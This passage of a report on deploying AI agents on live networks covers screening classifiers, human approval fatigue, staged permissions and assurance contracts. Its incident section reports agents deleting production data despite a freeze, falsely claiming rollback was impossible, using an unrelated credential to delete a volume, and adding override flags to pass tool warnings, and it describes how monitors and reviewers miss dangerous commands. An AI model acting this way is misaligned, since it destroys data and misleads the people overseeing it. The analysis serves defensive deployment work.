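Dangerous actions are rare in normal service, so even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a screening model catches 83% of these and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, as Anthropic's did. A million actions include 100 dangerous ones, of which the model catches 83 and misses 17. It also flags about 4,000 harmless actions, so only about 2% of its flags are real. In general,

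share of flags that are real = *πs* ÷ [*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*],

where *π* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *s* is the share of those that the model catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, 68% of the flags would be real.

This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because a large share of their actions are dangerous. In OSGuard's set of single actions, 40% were unsafe, and 84% of the actions the best model flagged were unsafe. With the same error rates, if only 1 action in 10,000 were unsafe, fewer than 1 in 1,000 flagged actions would be unsafe.

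The telecom agent makes 500 changes a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is a severe error. Anthropic's error rates would give these results:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Severe commands missed per year | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| False alarms per day | 42 | 2 |

Two false alarms a day are easy to handle, but three misses a year is about 300 times the operator's ceiling of one severe outage in 100 years. Even with the stricter first stage, the miss rate is about 120 times that ceiling. It would make sense to use the stricter setting only for the ten daily core changes, where it would cause less than one false alarm a day, and to rely on fixed limits for most of the risk reduction.

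### How often people notice

Human approvers face the same imbalance, since nearly everything they see is harmless. They can lose attention after answering many requests (approval fatigue) or accept what a machine proposes without checking it (automation bias). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue.

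Anthropic reported in its account of the classifier that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

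The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The experiment may understate how often people catch dangerous actions. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with nothing at stake, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. A network engineer accountable for outages would probably look more closely. But the layered calculation for the telecom operator assumed that human approval stops half of the severe commands that reach it. If approval stops only 13.6%, expected severe outages rise from 0.009 a year to about 0.016, above the ceiling.

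*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

Time pressure is likely to make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely they oversee an agent varies with time pressure, risk and their trust in the tool. It did not measure how many errors they miss as a result. The participants in the two review experiments here were testers and volunteers, so their detection rates may not hold for control-room staff dealing with a live fault.

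### Ways to improve review

Showing reviewers what an action would do has the most direct experimental support. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 proposals each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, a user had allowed an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asked to send a file with an ordinary name that it had built from raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

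| Display | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether stating the combined effect helped further is uncertain, since the estimated reduction of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals with each of the fuller displays. Better review also took about twice as long as a glance at a short description, and the extra 17 seconds could matter on a failing grid, though not for an antenna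 adjustment.

The evidence for sending people fewer requests is weaker. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guardrail that escalates 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that escalates five, because routine requests use up the attention needed for dangerous ones. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this argument, but Anthropic did not test whether sending fewer requests would restore attention.

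How the operator chooses which actions need approval also affects how many dangerous ones are stopped. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote permission rules in advance. Compared with people who were asked each time, they got fewer prompts about actions that went too far but approved more of those actions, and the design blocked fewer of them. Of the 148 such actions that ran, users had approved 133. One reason is that only 26 of the 140 rules settled a decision in advance, while the other 114 deferred it to a later prompt. Firm prohibitions would probably have worked better. In this study, a ban on the private-data category would have blocked every unwanted action in that category without blocking any that the task required.

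Operators could also ask people to review a whole plan instead of each command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, even if they consider it safe.

Planted test cases are a good way to measure reviewers. The telecom operator could occasionally show its engineers a dangerous command that can't run, as Anthropic did, and count how many they stop. If they stop 35 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 56% and 81%, which is precise enough to calculate when to ask a person. Anthropic planted only one command per session, so its experiment can't show whether regular tests would keep people alert.

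A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Two engineers who each miss 30% of errors would together miss 9% if their misses were independent. None of these experiments tested two people, but Anthropic's figures show how a person and a model would combine. People caught 15% of the planted commands that the classifier caught, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

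Letting people overrule the classifier could do much more harm. The classifier would flag about 15 of the telecom agent's 18 severe commands a year, but reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would approve about 13 of those 15. A flagged command should therefore stay blocked while the agent looks for a safer one. Auto mode only partly follows this rule. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed, but it may instead ask the user for approval. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

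### How far the results carry over to infrastructure

Screening models often do much worse on a new test, even when both tests concern software agents. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, compared several models on different benchmarks using the F1 score, which combines the share of dangers caught with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. One model, ShieldAgent, scored 0.83 on one benchmark and 0.18 on another. Moving from software to breakers, valves or radio equipment is a bigger change than moving between those benchmarks.

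The test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues is the closest to an operator's work because it includes service restarts and job cancellations, but its targets were still software. It contained only 143 forbidden actions, while about 5,500 are needed to show a miss rate of one in 1,800.

Anthropic describes its classifier as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". A later Anthropic experiment suggests that people rarely review commands carefully when they have to approve a long series of them. An operator should therefore test both the screening model and the human reviewers on its own network before relying on either. It can run the model for a few months without letting it block anything and count the false alarms. Engineers can also write dangerous commands based on past outages to see whether the model and the reviewers catch them. Until the operator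 has those results, it is safest to assume that neither reduces the number of severe errors.

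## Deployed systems and permission granted in stages

Some operators already let AI systems change live equipment. They have usually started by having the system only give advice or do one narrow job, and given it more authority later. Google's account of cooling its data centres is an early and fairly detailed example.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Staff vetted each recommendation and made the changes themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that staff learned from the recommendations but found they took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly at several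 sites.

It repeats four steps every five minutes:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, along with any that would break safety limits set by staff. From the rest, it chooses the action that should use the least energy.
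4. A local control system at the data centre checks the choice against its own limits and then carries it out.

If the AI breaks a safety limit, the cooling switches automatically to a neutral state. Staff can also end AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over without sudden changes. The arrangement resembles Simplex, although Gamble and Gao do not prove that the rules could recover from every state the AI might leave behind.

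When Google's system took direct control, cooling used 12% less energy per unit than before. Nine months later the saving was about 30%. Google had confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for greater safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

The savings are measured against past performance, so weather or new equipment may account for part of them. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often the local controls rejected an action or how often staff took over. An operator considering the same step would need those figures more than the size of the energy savings.

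### Autonomy levels in telecom networks

Telecom companies have since applied closed-loop control to many more jobs. Most describe their progress on a scale from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous), developed by the industry association TM Forum. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) lists the five tasks behind the scale: noticing what is happening, working out why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal. At level 4, the system performs the first four tasks, and people and machines share the goal-setting.

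Level 4 applies only to selected scenarios, each of which is one process in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. A company that announces level 4 has therefore usually automated a single job. The scale measures how much of the five tasks the system does and doesn't include an error rate, so a high level is weak evidence that the system does the work safely.

Australia's NBN Co received a score of 4.0 in June 2026 for managing its fixed wireless broadband, which serves 800,000 homes and businesses. In some weather, the atmosphere bends radio signals and causes interference. According to its supplier, Ericsson (2026), the system predicts the loss of speed, finds the cause, makes corrections and reverses them if necessary, all without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". The claim therefore doesn't cover unusual situations, where severe errors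 are most likely.

Telefónica has automated a repair for internet router connections that repeatedly switch on and off, which can happen because of a damaged fibre or a hot component. Operator Watch's *Why Telefónica’s Journey to Autonomous Network Level 4 Depends on Operations* (2026) explains that the system looks for the cause and tries to correct it. If that fails, it can block the faulty port and request a site visit. Telefónica credits the system with cutting the effect on services by 70%. Blocking the port is a sensible fallback as long as another route can carry the traffic.

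In Denmark, TDC NET's system cuts the energy its radio network needs to send each gigabyte by roughly 5%, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum*. Ericsson (2025) announced a level 4 autonomy validation for DNB in Malaysia, and TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation* reported two for True. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* gives fault-management scores for several other operators.

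| Operator | Job assessed | Latest level reported |
|---|---|---|
| NBN Co, Australia | Service quality, fixed wireless | 4.0 |
| DNB, Malaysia | Service quality, 5G | 4 |
| True, Thailand | Service quality; energy management | 4.0 for each |
| TDC NET, Denmark | Energy saving, radio network | 4 |
| China Mobile, Henan and Guangdong | Fault management, internet routers | 4.0 |
| AIS, Thailand | Fault management, radio network; core | 3.8; 3.6 |
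| stc, Saudi Arabia | Fault management, internet routers | 3.6 |
| Telefónica, three countries | Whole network, by its own assessment | 3.42 |

Telefónica's figure is an average across Spain, Germany and Brazil at the end of 2025, up from about 1.1 when its programme began in 2021. By September 2026 the company had 15 uses at level 4, and it aims for an average of 3.75 by 2028 and 4 by 2030. Autonomy differs widely between parts of the network, with internet routing the most autonomous in all three countries and cloud the least. The company's board now follows the average alongside revenue, which could tempt managers to raise a system's authority before they have the evidence to justify it.

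Automation is least advanced where a wrong command can do the most harm. Bain found an average automation level of 3.9 for energy saving, service quality and network optimisation, but 1.9 for change management, which covers everything from setting up a service to upgrading the network. The upgrade that brought down Rogers's network in 2022 was a change of this kind. Bain attributes the low score to old support systems, equipment from many vendors and data scattered across departments, though these obstacles have probably also prevented some outages by slowing automation.

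### Cloud repair and grid control rooms

Agents that work on real cloud services and networks mostly read data and diagnose faults. Six of the eight read-only systems in the survey by Bilal and colleagues had worked with production systems or real incidents. Of the five that could propose or make limited changes, only one had evidence from real operations, and the other four had run in controlled settings such as test environments. MonitorAssistant, one of the advisory systems, helps cloud engineers configure monitoring and interpret alarms but leaves repairs to them.

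Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have agents they haven't described publicly. Still, most cloud operators would be reluctant to let newer agents work alone, given their repair rates of 40% to 79% in test environments.

Most uses reported so far in grid control rooms are also advisory. Grid operators probably have fewer safe places to begin than telecom companies. A telecom company can try an agent on one antenna out of thousands, but switching one transmission line changes the flow of power on many others.

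### Unreported failures and missing comparisons

Companies choose what to publish about their AI systems and have good reasons to publish successes. Independent checking has helped somewhat. Operators mostly graded their own network autonomy until June 2025, when TM Forum began to validate levels as a third party, according to STL Partners' *What I learned at Innovate Asia about the progress of network autonomy*. In March 2026, TM Forum agreed to work with CAICT, a Chinese research institute, to validate level 4 autonomy in live networks, according to Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation* (2026). TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026) reports that TM Forum awarded more than 35 further validations that November.

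A validation still covers only the scenario submitted. The scenarios operators tested in 2025 scored 3.7 on average, but Bain places most telecom companies at level 1 or 2 across all their work. The validated networks also belong to fewer companies than the length of the list suggests. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* lists the 21 that received certificates at a 2025 event, and 11 of them are regional units of China Mobile or China Telecom.

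Industry-wide estimates of network autonomy vary widely. A TM Forum survey of 80 companies found 21% at level 3 or above, while an Accenture study placed 79% of telecom companies at level 0 or 1. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports both figures and adds that TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* gives an average level of 1.9, and only 6% of operators report level 4.

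Reports of benefits seldom have a comparison group. TM Forum's *ANL4 deployment at scale is limited until it can be trusted* describes AI agents that handle faults for the Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Repairs became 20% faster and major incidents fell by 20%. An Indosat executive also credits the project with 29% more traffic and about 10% more revenue per customer. Better fault handling alone is unlikely to explain all of these gains, and its share can't be determined without data from similar regions that lacked the agents. An operator could measure the effect by introducing an agent in a randomly chosen half of its regions and comparing them with the rest.

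Reports of failures are even harder to find. The accounts from NBN Co, Telefónica and Indosat give no count of wrong actions or rollbacks. T-Mobile's chief technology officer told an industry conference that its autonomous network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, but did not say how many made service worse. Even if none had caused a severe error, the rule of three would exclude only severe-error rates above one in 10,000. Adjustments made during one storm also have too much in common to count as 30,000 independent trials.

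These deployments are good evidence that AI systems can do useful work on live networks within narrow limits. They provide almost no evidence about how often severe errors occur, so an operator has to collect its own data on that.

### Six stages of permission

An operator can collect evidence of how well an agent performs, while limiting the harm from mistakes, by giving it a little authority, recording what happens and extending that authority only if the record is good enough. Each permission stage is a defined level of authority with conditions for moving up or down.

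| Stage | What the agent may do | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Query telemetry and logs | Whether it finds the relevant evidence |
| Silent trial | Propose commands that staff don't see while they work | How often it agrees with engineers |
| Recommendation | Show its proposals to engineers, who enter the commands | Which proposals engineers reject, and why |
| Approved execution | Run a command after a person approves it | Whether its commands and rollbacks work on live equipment |
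| Bounded unsupervised execution | Run one class of command alone, within fixed limits | How often it makes errors without a reviewer |
| Wider autonomy | Run more classes, or work within looser limits | Whether the earlier record holds for the new work |

A silent trial is safe and takes little effort, but it measures how often the agent agrees with engineers, not how often it is right. Suppose the telecom agent and the engineers choose the same action for 930 of 1,000 faults. Both may have been wrong in some of those cases. In the other 70, only the engineers' choice runs, so nobody sees what the agent's would have done. Other engineers can still compare the two choices without knowing which was the agent's.

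The recommendation stage has a different bias. Engineers who have seen the agent's answer may stop looking for a better one, so this stage should come after the silent trial. At the approval stage, rejections understate the number of errors. If reviewers miss 30% of wrong commands and reject seven, the agent probably proposed about ten wrong commands, and about three of them ran. The operator therefore has to count bad outcomes as well as rejections.

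Operators should grant authority for one class of action at a time, such as restarting a redundant function, and never to the agent as a whole. An agent's good record with antennas is poor evidence that it can handle routing safely. Rogers' risk algorithm relied on this kind of evidence before the 2022 outage. TM Forum's scenarios are also too broad a basis for granting authority, since fault management on internet routers can include both blocking one port and redirecting a region's traffic.

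### The operational assurance contract

Bilal and colleagues propose that each level of authority should have an "operational assurance contract", a specification of what the agent may do and what has to accompany it. They write the contract for level *k* as

*C_k* = (*T_k*, *R_k*, *G_k*, *U_k*, *B_k*),

where *T* is the set of permitted tools, *R* the evidence the agent must collect, *G* the checks it can't bypass, *U* the rules for rollout, rollback and audit, and *B* the budgets for cost, time, uncertainty and risk. Condensed, their requirements for the four levels in their survey are:

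| | Copilot | Analyst | Planner | Closed-loop controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search and summarise | Also run diagnostic tools | Also draft changes and run a few approved commands | Read continuously and issue commands within a narrow range |
| Evidence | Sources and their age | Rival explanations and checks for contradictions | The exact change, its preconditions, its risk and proof that rollback is possible | What triggered the action, and evidence of recovery |
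| Gates | Citation and privacy rules | Stop rules and no unsupervised changes | Policy and safety checks | Strict limits on action and constant monitoring |
| Budgets | Number of queries | Queries and time | Time and risk | Frequency of action and risk |
| Rollback | Not needed | Not needed | Staged rollout with a rollback plan | Automatic |
| Audit | Record of evidence | Also discarded explanations | Signed record of each change | Signed log and regular review of repeated actions |

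The copilot matches the read-only stage, and the closed-loop controller matches the two unsupervised ones. The planner covers more than one stage because it may draft a change that an engineer enters or run one an engineer has approved.

An agent satisfies its contract on a run only if it collects all the required evidence, stays within every budget, passes the gate before each action it executes, and follows the rules for rollout, rollback and audit. A run can therefore fix the fault and still violate the contract. If the telecom agent restarts the right function without first checking that the second copy is working, calls recover, but only by luck. The operator should count that run as a failure when deciding whether to promote the agent.

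The contract also needs stop rules that software can enforce. Bilal and colleagues suggest stopping when a budget runs out, required evidence is missing, a check fails, readings keep contradicting each other or a request exceeds the agent's authority. They point out that their own procedure could loop forever, because an agent that keeps producing empty plans may never use up its budget. A limit on the number of plans would prevent this.

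Another of their rules applies when an instruction is ambiguous. If two changes both pass every check but would send some traffic along different paths, the agent must ask the operator which one they want. When a change needs approval, the reviewer should receive the exact command, its preconditions, the completed checks, the rollout plan, the rollback triggers and links to the evidence.

The contract is a template that Bilal and colleagues assembled from existing research, and no operator is known to have tested all of it. Credentials, gateways and timers have to enforce its terms, since a written document can't. The contract is useful because it makes missing items easy to spot. For example, an operator that can't fill in the rollback row for an action isn't ready to let an agent perform it.

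### Promoting the restart action

The fictional telecom operator wants to move one action, restarting a redundant function, from approved execution to bounded unsupervised execution. According to the earlier calculation, the agent can act alone while the second copy is working if it is wrong less than 3.6% of the time. The operator estimates that the agent is wrong once in 200 restarts, and wants to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 3.6%.

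By the rule of three, 84 restarts without an error would be enough. But an agent that is wrong once in 200 restarts has only a 66% chance of getting through 84 without an error, so this test would often reject an agent that is good enough. A longer test can allow a few errors:

| Errors allowed | Restarts needed | Chance that an agent with a 1 in 200 error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 66% |
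| 1 | 133 | 86% |
| 2 | 180 | 94% |

The operator chooses the last test before the trial begins. If it waited for the results and picked a test the agent had passed, it could no longer claim 95% confidence. At two restarts a day, the trial takes 90 days. An error is any restart that made service worse, that a reviewer correctly rejected or that violated the contract.

The test covers only restarts made while the second copy is in service. If that copy is down, the limit falls to about 1 in 2,800, and proving that the agent meets it would take about 8,400 restarts without an error, or more than 11 years. The operator therefore defines the class as restarting one function while its second copy is in service and nobody is working on either. An interlock outside the agent checks this condition just before the command runs. During the trial, engineers switch off a second copy on a test system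 and confirm that the interlock blocks the restart.

Suppose the agent makes one error in 180 restarts and passes. Its new contract might read:

- **Tools:** restart one function from a fixed list, with credentials that permit nothing else.
- **Evidence:** two independent readings, less than a minute old, that show the partner is working.
- **Gates:** the interlock and the operator's calendar of maintenance work.
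- **Budgets:** four restarts a day, and no more than one for the same function.
- **Rollback:** if the function isn't healthy within five minutes, traffic stays on the partner and an engineer takes over.
- **Audit:** a log the agent can't edit, from which an engineer checks ten restarts a month.

Without reviews, about 2.6 more wrong restarts will run each year, costing roughly $5,000 at $2,000 each. The operator saves $36,500 a year by skipping 730 reviews at $50 each, so the promotion is worthwhile. Promotion would not be worthwhile for changes to regional routing. Proving that core changes meet their much stricter limit would take 300 years, so a good record alone can never justify removing the reviewer for them.

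### Demotion and resets

Demoting an agent should take less evidence than promoting it, because an unnecessary return to approval costs only $50 a restart. The operator might require approval again after three wrong restarts in any 100. An agent whose error rate rose to 10% would reach that limit after about 30 restarts, or 15 days, and would have done $6,000 of harm by then. False demotions would be uncommon, because an agent that was still wrong only once in 200 restarts would have about a 1.4% chance of making three errors in a given 100.

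Some events should lead to the immediate suspension of a class of action, however good its average record. These include a restart while the partner was down, a command outside the permitted class, a failed rollback or a gap in the log. Each means that a guardrail has failed, and the calculation behind the promotion assumed that the guardrails worked. If the cause was a shared source, such as false telemetry, every class of action that relies on it should be suspended too. Software outside the agent should carry out the demotion, and engineers must be available to take over the work.

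An agent should lose permission to act unsupervised when it gets a new model version, or when its instructions, tools, data sources or the equipment it restarts change substantially. A change to the interlock requires new tests of the interlock.

If the supplier replaces the model every three months and each replacement restarts a 90-day trial, the trial will take up almost the whole life of each version. The operator can negotiate the right to keep a version for longer. It can also run the new version silently while the old one continues to work, then move the new version to approved execution once it has handled the stored test cases and recent faults well. The old version keeps its permission until the new one has qualified for its own, so the operator always has a tested agent to use.

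### Whether people should govern policies or decisions

Equipment vendors generally want people to set the rules and agents to make the routine decisions. Nokia's Oguz Sunay told Fierce Network that human judgement belongs "at the governance and approval layer, rather than at every routine decision". Ericsson's *Networks that reason and act* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which people would define goals and limits, an independent check would verify that each action is beneficial before it runs, and agents would ask for help with situations they can't handle.

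The vendors gain from wider use of the systems they sell, but Anthropic's experiment on human review partly supports their position, because testers missed most of the planted commands. For restarts and antenna adjustments, engineers' time is better spent setting limits and investigating errors than reviewing each action.

The argument is weaker for rare, high-impact changes, because it depends on people having written the right policy in advance. People often leave limits unstated, as in the test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues. Ericsson's proposal also relies on agents to recognise when a task is beyond their ability, and agents tend to be overconfident. Changes to the core should therefore still require individual approval, with a simulation first and enough time to study the result.

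Operators have been more cautious than the vendors' plans suggest. Deutsche Telekom still requires human approval for critical changes. TeckNexus research on 50 operators, cited by Telecoms Tech News, found none that had removed people from handling exceptions. TM Forum names lack of trust as a core barrier to level 4 and attributes it to invented answers, wrongly executed commands and actions outside the agent's limits. Old systems and a shortage of skilled staff also hold companies back, according to the Accenture study.

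Another reason is that operators often can't show what an agent did. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy is safe if an operator can't prove what the agent did, why, or whether it stayed within its limits. Newman, in *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*, reports that in a survey of 130 operators, 72% were confident that their AI was trustworthy but only 14% could produce evidence that an outsider could review. Newman found no sign that deployment was outpacing governance. The rules mostly exist, but few companies can show that their systems follow them. Some also face pressure from their boards. One operator's chief AI officer told TM Forum's researchers of having "never seen risk appetites of boards be this massive".

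Liability is also unsettled. Nokia and Ericsson told Fierce Network that responsibility for an outage would depend on the design of the deployment, the contracts, the law, the facts of the incident and the authority the operator had granted. An operator that logs the permission stage and contract in force for every command can at least show what authority it had granted.

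## Incidents in which automated actions damaged live systems

Telecom operators publish little about their AI systems' mistakes, so much of the public detail about severe errors comes from software companies and developers whose own systems went down or lost data. Four incidents between July 2025 and July 2026 are documented in enough detail to identify the command or type of change, the permission that allowed it and the recovery. In each, an agent had access to production (the live system), and no check outside the agent stopped the command.

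### Replit: a test database that was also the live one

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the AI agent of the coding platform Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and according to SaaStr his instructions to the agent included eleven warnings in capital letters. Heise reports, based on the agent's own explanation in Lemkin's screenshots, that the agent then found what looked like an empty database and ran the command `npm run db:push`.

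Commands of this kind change a database to match the design in the code. They can delete any data that no longer fits the design (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). Lemkin lost 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The accounts don't include how long the deletion took.

The agent could do this because Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production. The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says the platform could not enforce it.

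The agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Heise reports that there was a backup to import. The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that a whole project can be restored with one click. SaaStr's account says that the agent "lied", but more usefully explains that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Staff need recovery instructions they can follow without asking the agent.

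The seriousness of the loss is also unclear. SaaStr describes the data as live business data, but Heise reports that Lemkin later called the project a demo app that contained real data. Replit has since separated its development and production databases, and its documentation says the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy. Unlike the freeze, that limit holds even if the agent ignores its instructions.

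### Kiro: a repair that began with deletion

In December 2025, engineers at AWS let the company's coding agent, Kiro, resolve a problem on its own. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, published by The Decoder, cites a Financial Times report that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate" the environment it was working on, causing a 13-hour outage. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, identifies the action as a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, a tool that creates and removes whole sets of cloud resources. Customers lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows them their spending.

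Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had asked about it, and that any tool or person with the same access could have caused it. Quinn replies that the region was AWS's separate section for mainland China, so the service failed for that whole section.

Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS* says that Kiro inherited an engineer's overly broad permissions and so acted without the usual sign-off by several people. The Decoder, however, reports that peer review became mandatory only afterwards. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false". According to Gizmodo, the second event did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so Amazon and the Financial Times may partly disagree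 about what counts as an outage.

Amazon is right that narrower access would have prevented the damage, but the AI's judgment also contributed. The outage happened because the agent had permission to delete and treated deletion as a reasonable repair. An engineer might hold the same permission for years without using it that way. Amazon's published remedy includes mandatory peer review for production access, but removing the permission would be more dependable, because the reviewers in Anthropic's experiment let many dangerous commands through.

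AI advice can cause an outage too. Quinn describes a later incident on Amazon's shopping site in which, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from outdated internal documents. Staged rollout is therefore useful even when a person enters the command.

### PocketOS: nine seconds and a borrowed credential

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database.

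The agent needed a token, a digital key that authorises commands, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. The agent used it to send a `volumeDelete` command for the production volume to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nine seconds later, the database and the backups Crane could see were gone.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

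Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees about the command but differs on three points:

| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Railway's tokens can't be restricted | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| Backups | Stored in the same volume and deleted with it | Separate disaster backups existed, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |
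| Recovery | A three-month-old backup, with large gaps | All data recovered |

Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts of the recovery probably differ because Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion and Abdelwahab wrote later. The dispute about tokens matters less than it seems, because Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process made it unclear which kind of token to choose.

Railway's dashboard already had the missing guardrail: anyone who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it. Abdelwahab had described the software behind this delay in an earlier article. But commands sent directly by other programs, as the agent's was, took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to those commands too. An operator should check every route to a dangerous command, including old ones that staff no longer use.

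Crane calls the agent's later explanation a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can write a plausible explanation of any mistake. The agent said it had broken a rule, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and doesn't mention storage volumes. Written rules leave gaps like this, and Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

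### July 2026: a comparison that erased its target

On 28 July 2026, a developer had Claude Opus 5 repair the database design of a personal website. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer had given the agent access to the production database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's design.

For some comparisons, Prisma rebuilds the design from its history in a disposable "shadow database". Madden, who leads Prisma's engineering, explains that the tool wipes this database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables about ten minutes into the session.

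Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the losses included nearly 130 entries about software tools, user accounts and reviews. Two tables vanished completely because the outdated history didn't contain them. The agent then stopped and reported that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

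The details come from one anonymous Reddit post, so they are less certain than those of the other cases. The mechanism is credible because Prisma warns about the same mistake in its documentation.

A risk score based on the type of command could easily have missed this one, since `diff` sounds harmless and the danger came from one address. A useful check would have compared that address with a list of production databases and blocked the command if it matched.

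Madden also explains why warnings offer little protection. When a tool stops an unattended command, its error message often names the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task may add that option. In one case, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to production. Madden's article promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database and rejects a change if the database isn't in the expected state. But Madden accepts that no tool can stop an agent that holds the database's credentials from connecting to it directly.

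### The same weaknesses without AI

Ordinary automation has caused much larger failures in similar ways. Facebook (2021) reports that on 4 October 2021, during maintenance of the backbone network that links its data centres, someone issued a command to assess available capacity and disconnected every data centre. A program that audits such commands should have stopped it but had a bug. Communications of the ACM notes that Facebook never published the exact command or details of the bug.

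A second piece of automation made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which supply its internet addresses, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach a data centre. This is sensible when one server has a bad connection, but the backbone was down, so all the servers withdrew even though they still worked.

Engineers couldn't connect remotely, even over the separate network intended for emergencies, and many of their diagnostic tools depended on the unreachable DNS servers. They had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. They then restored services gradually, because a sudden jump in demand could have damaged electrical systems.

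The DynamoDB outage of October 2025 began with an out-of-date check. AWS restored the missing addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but most of the disruption came later, and the whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours. A system that manages physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When DynamoDB returned, this system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts timed out, and new attempts joined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers had to slow the incoming work and restart machines selectively.

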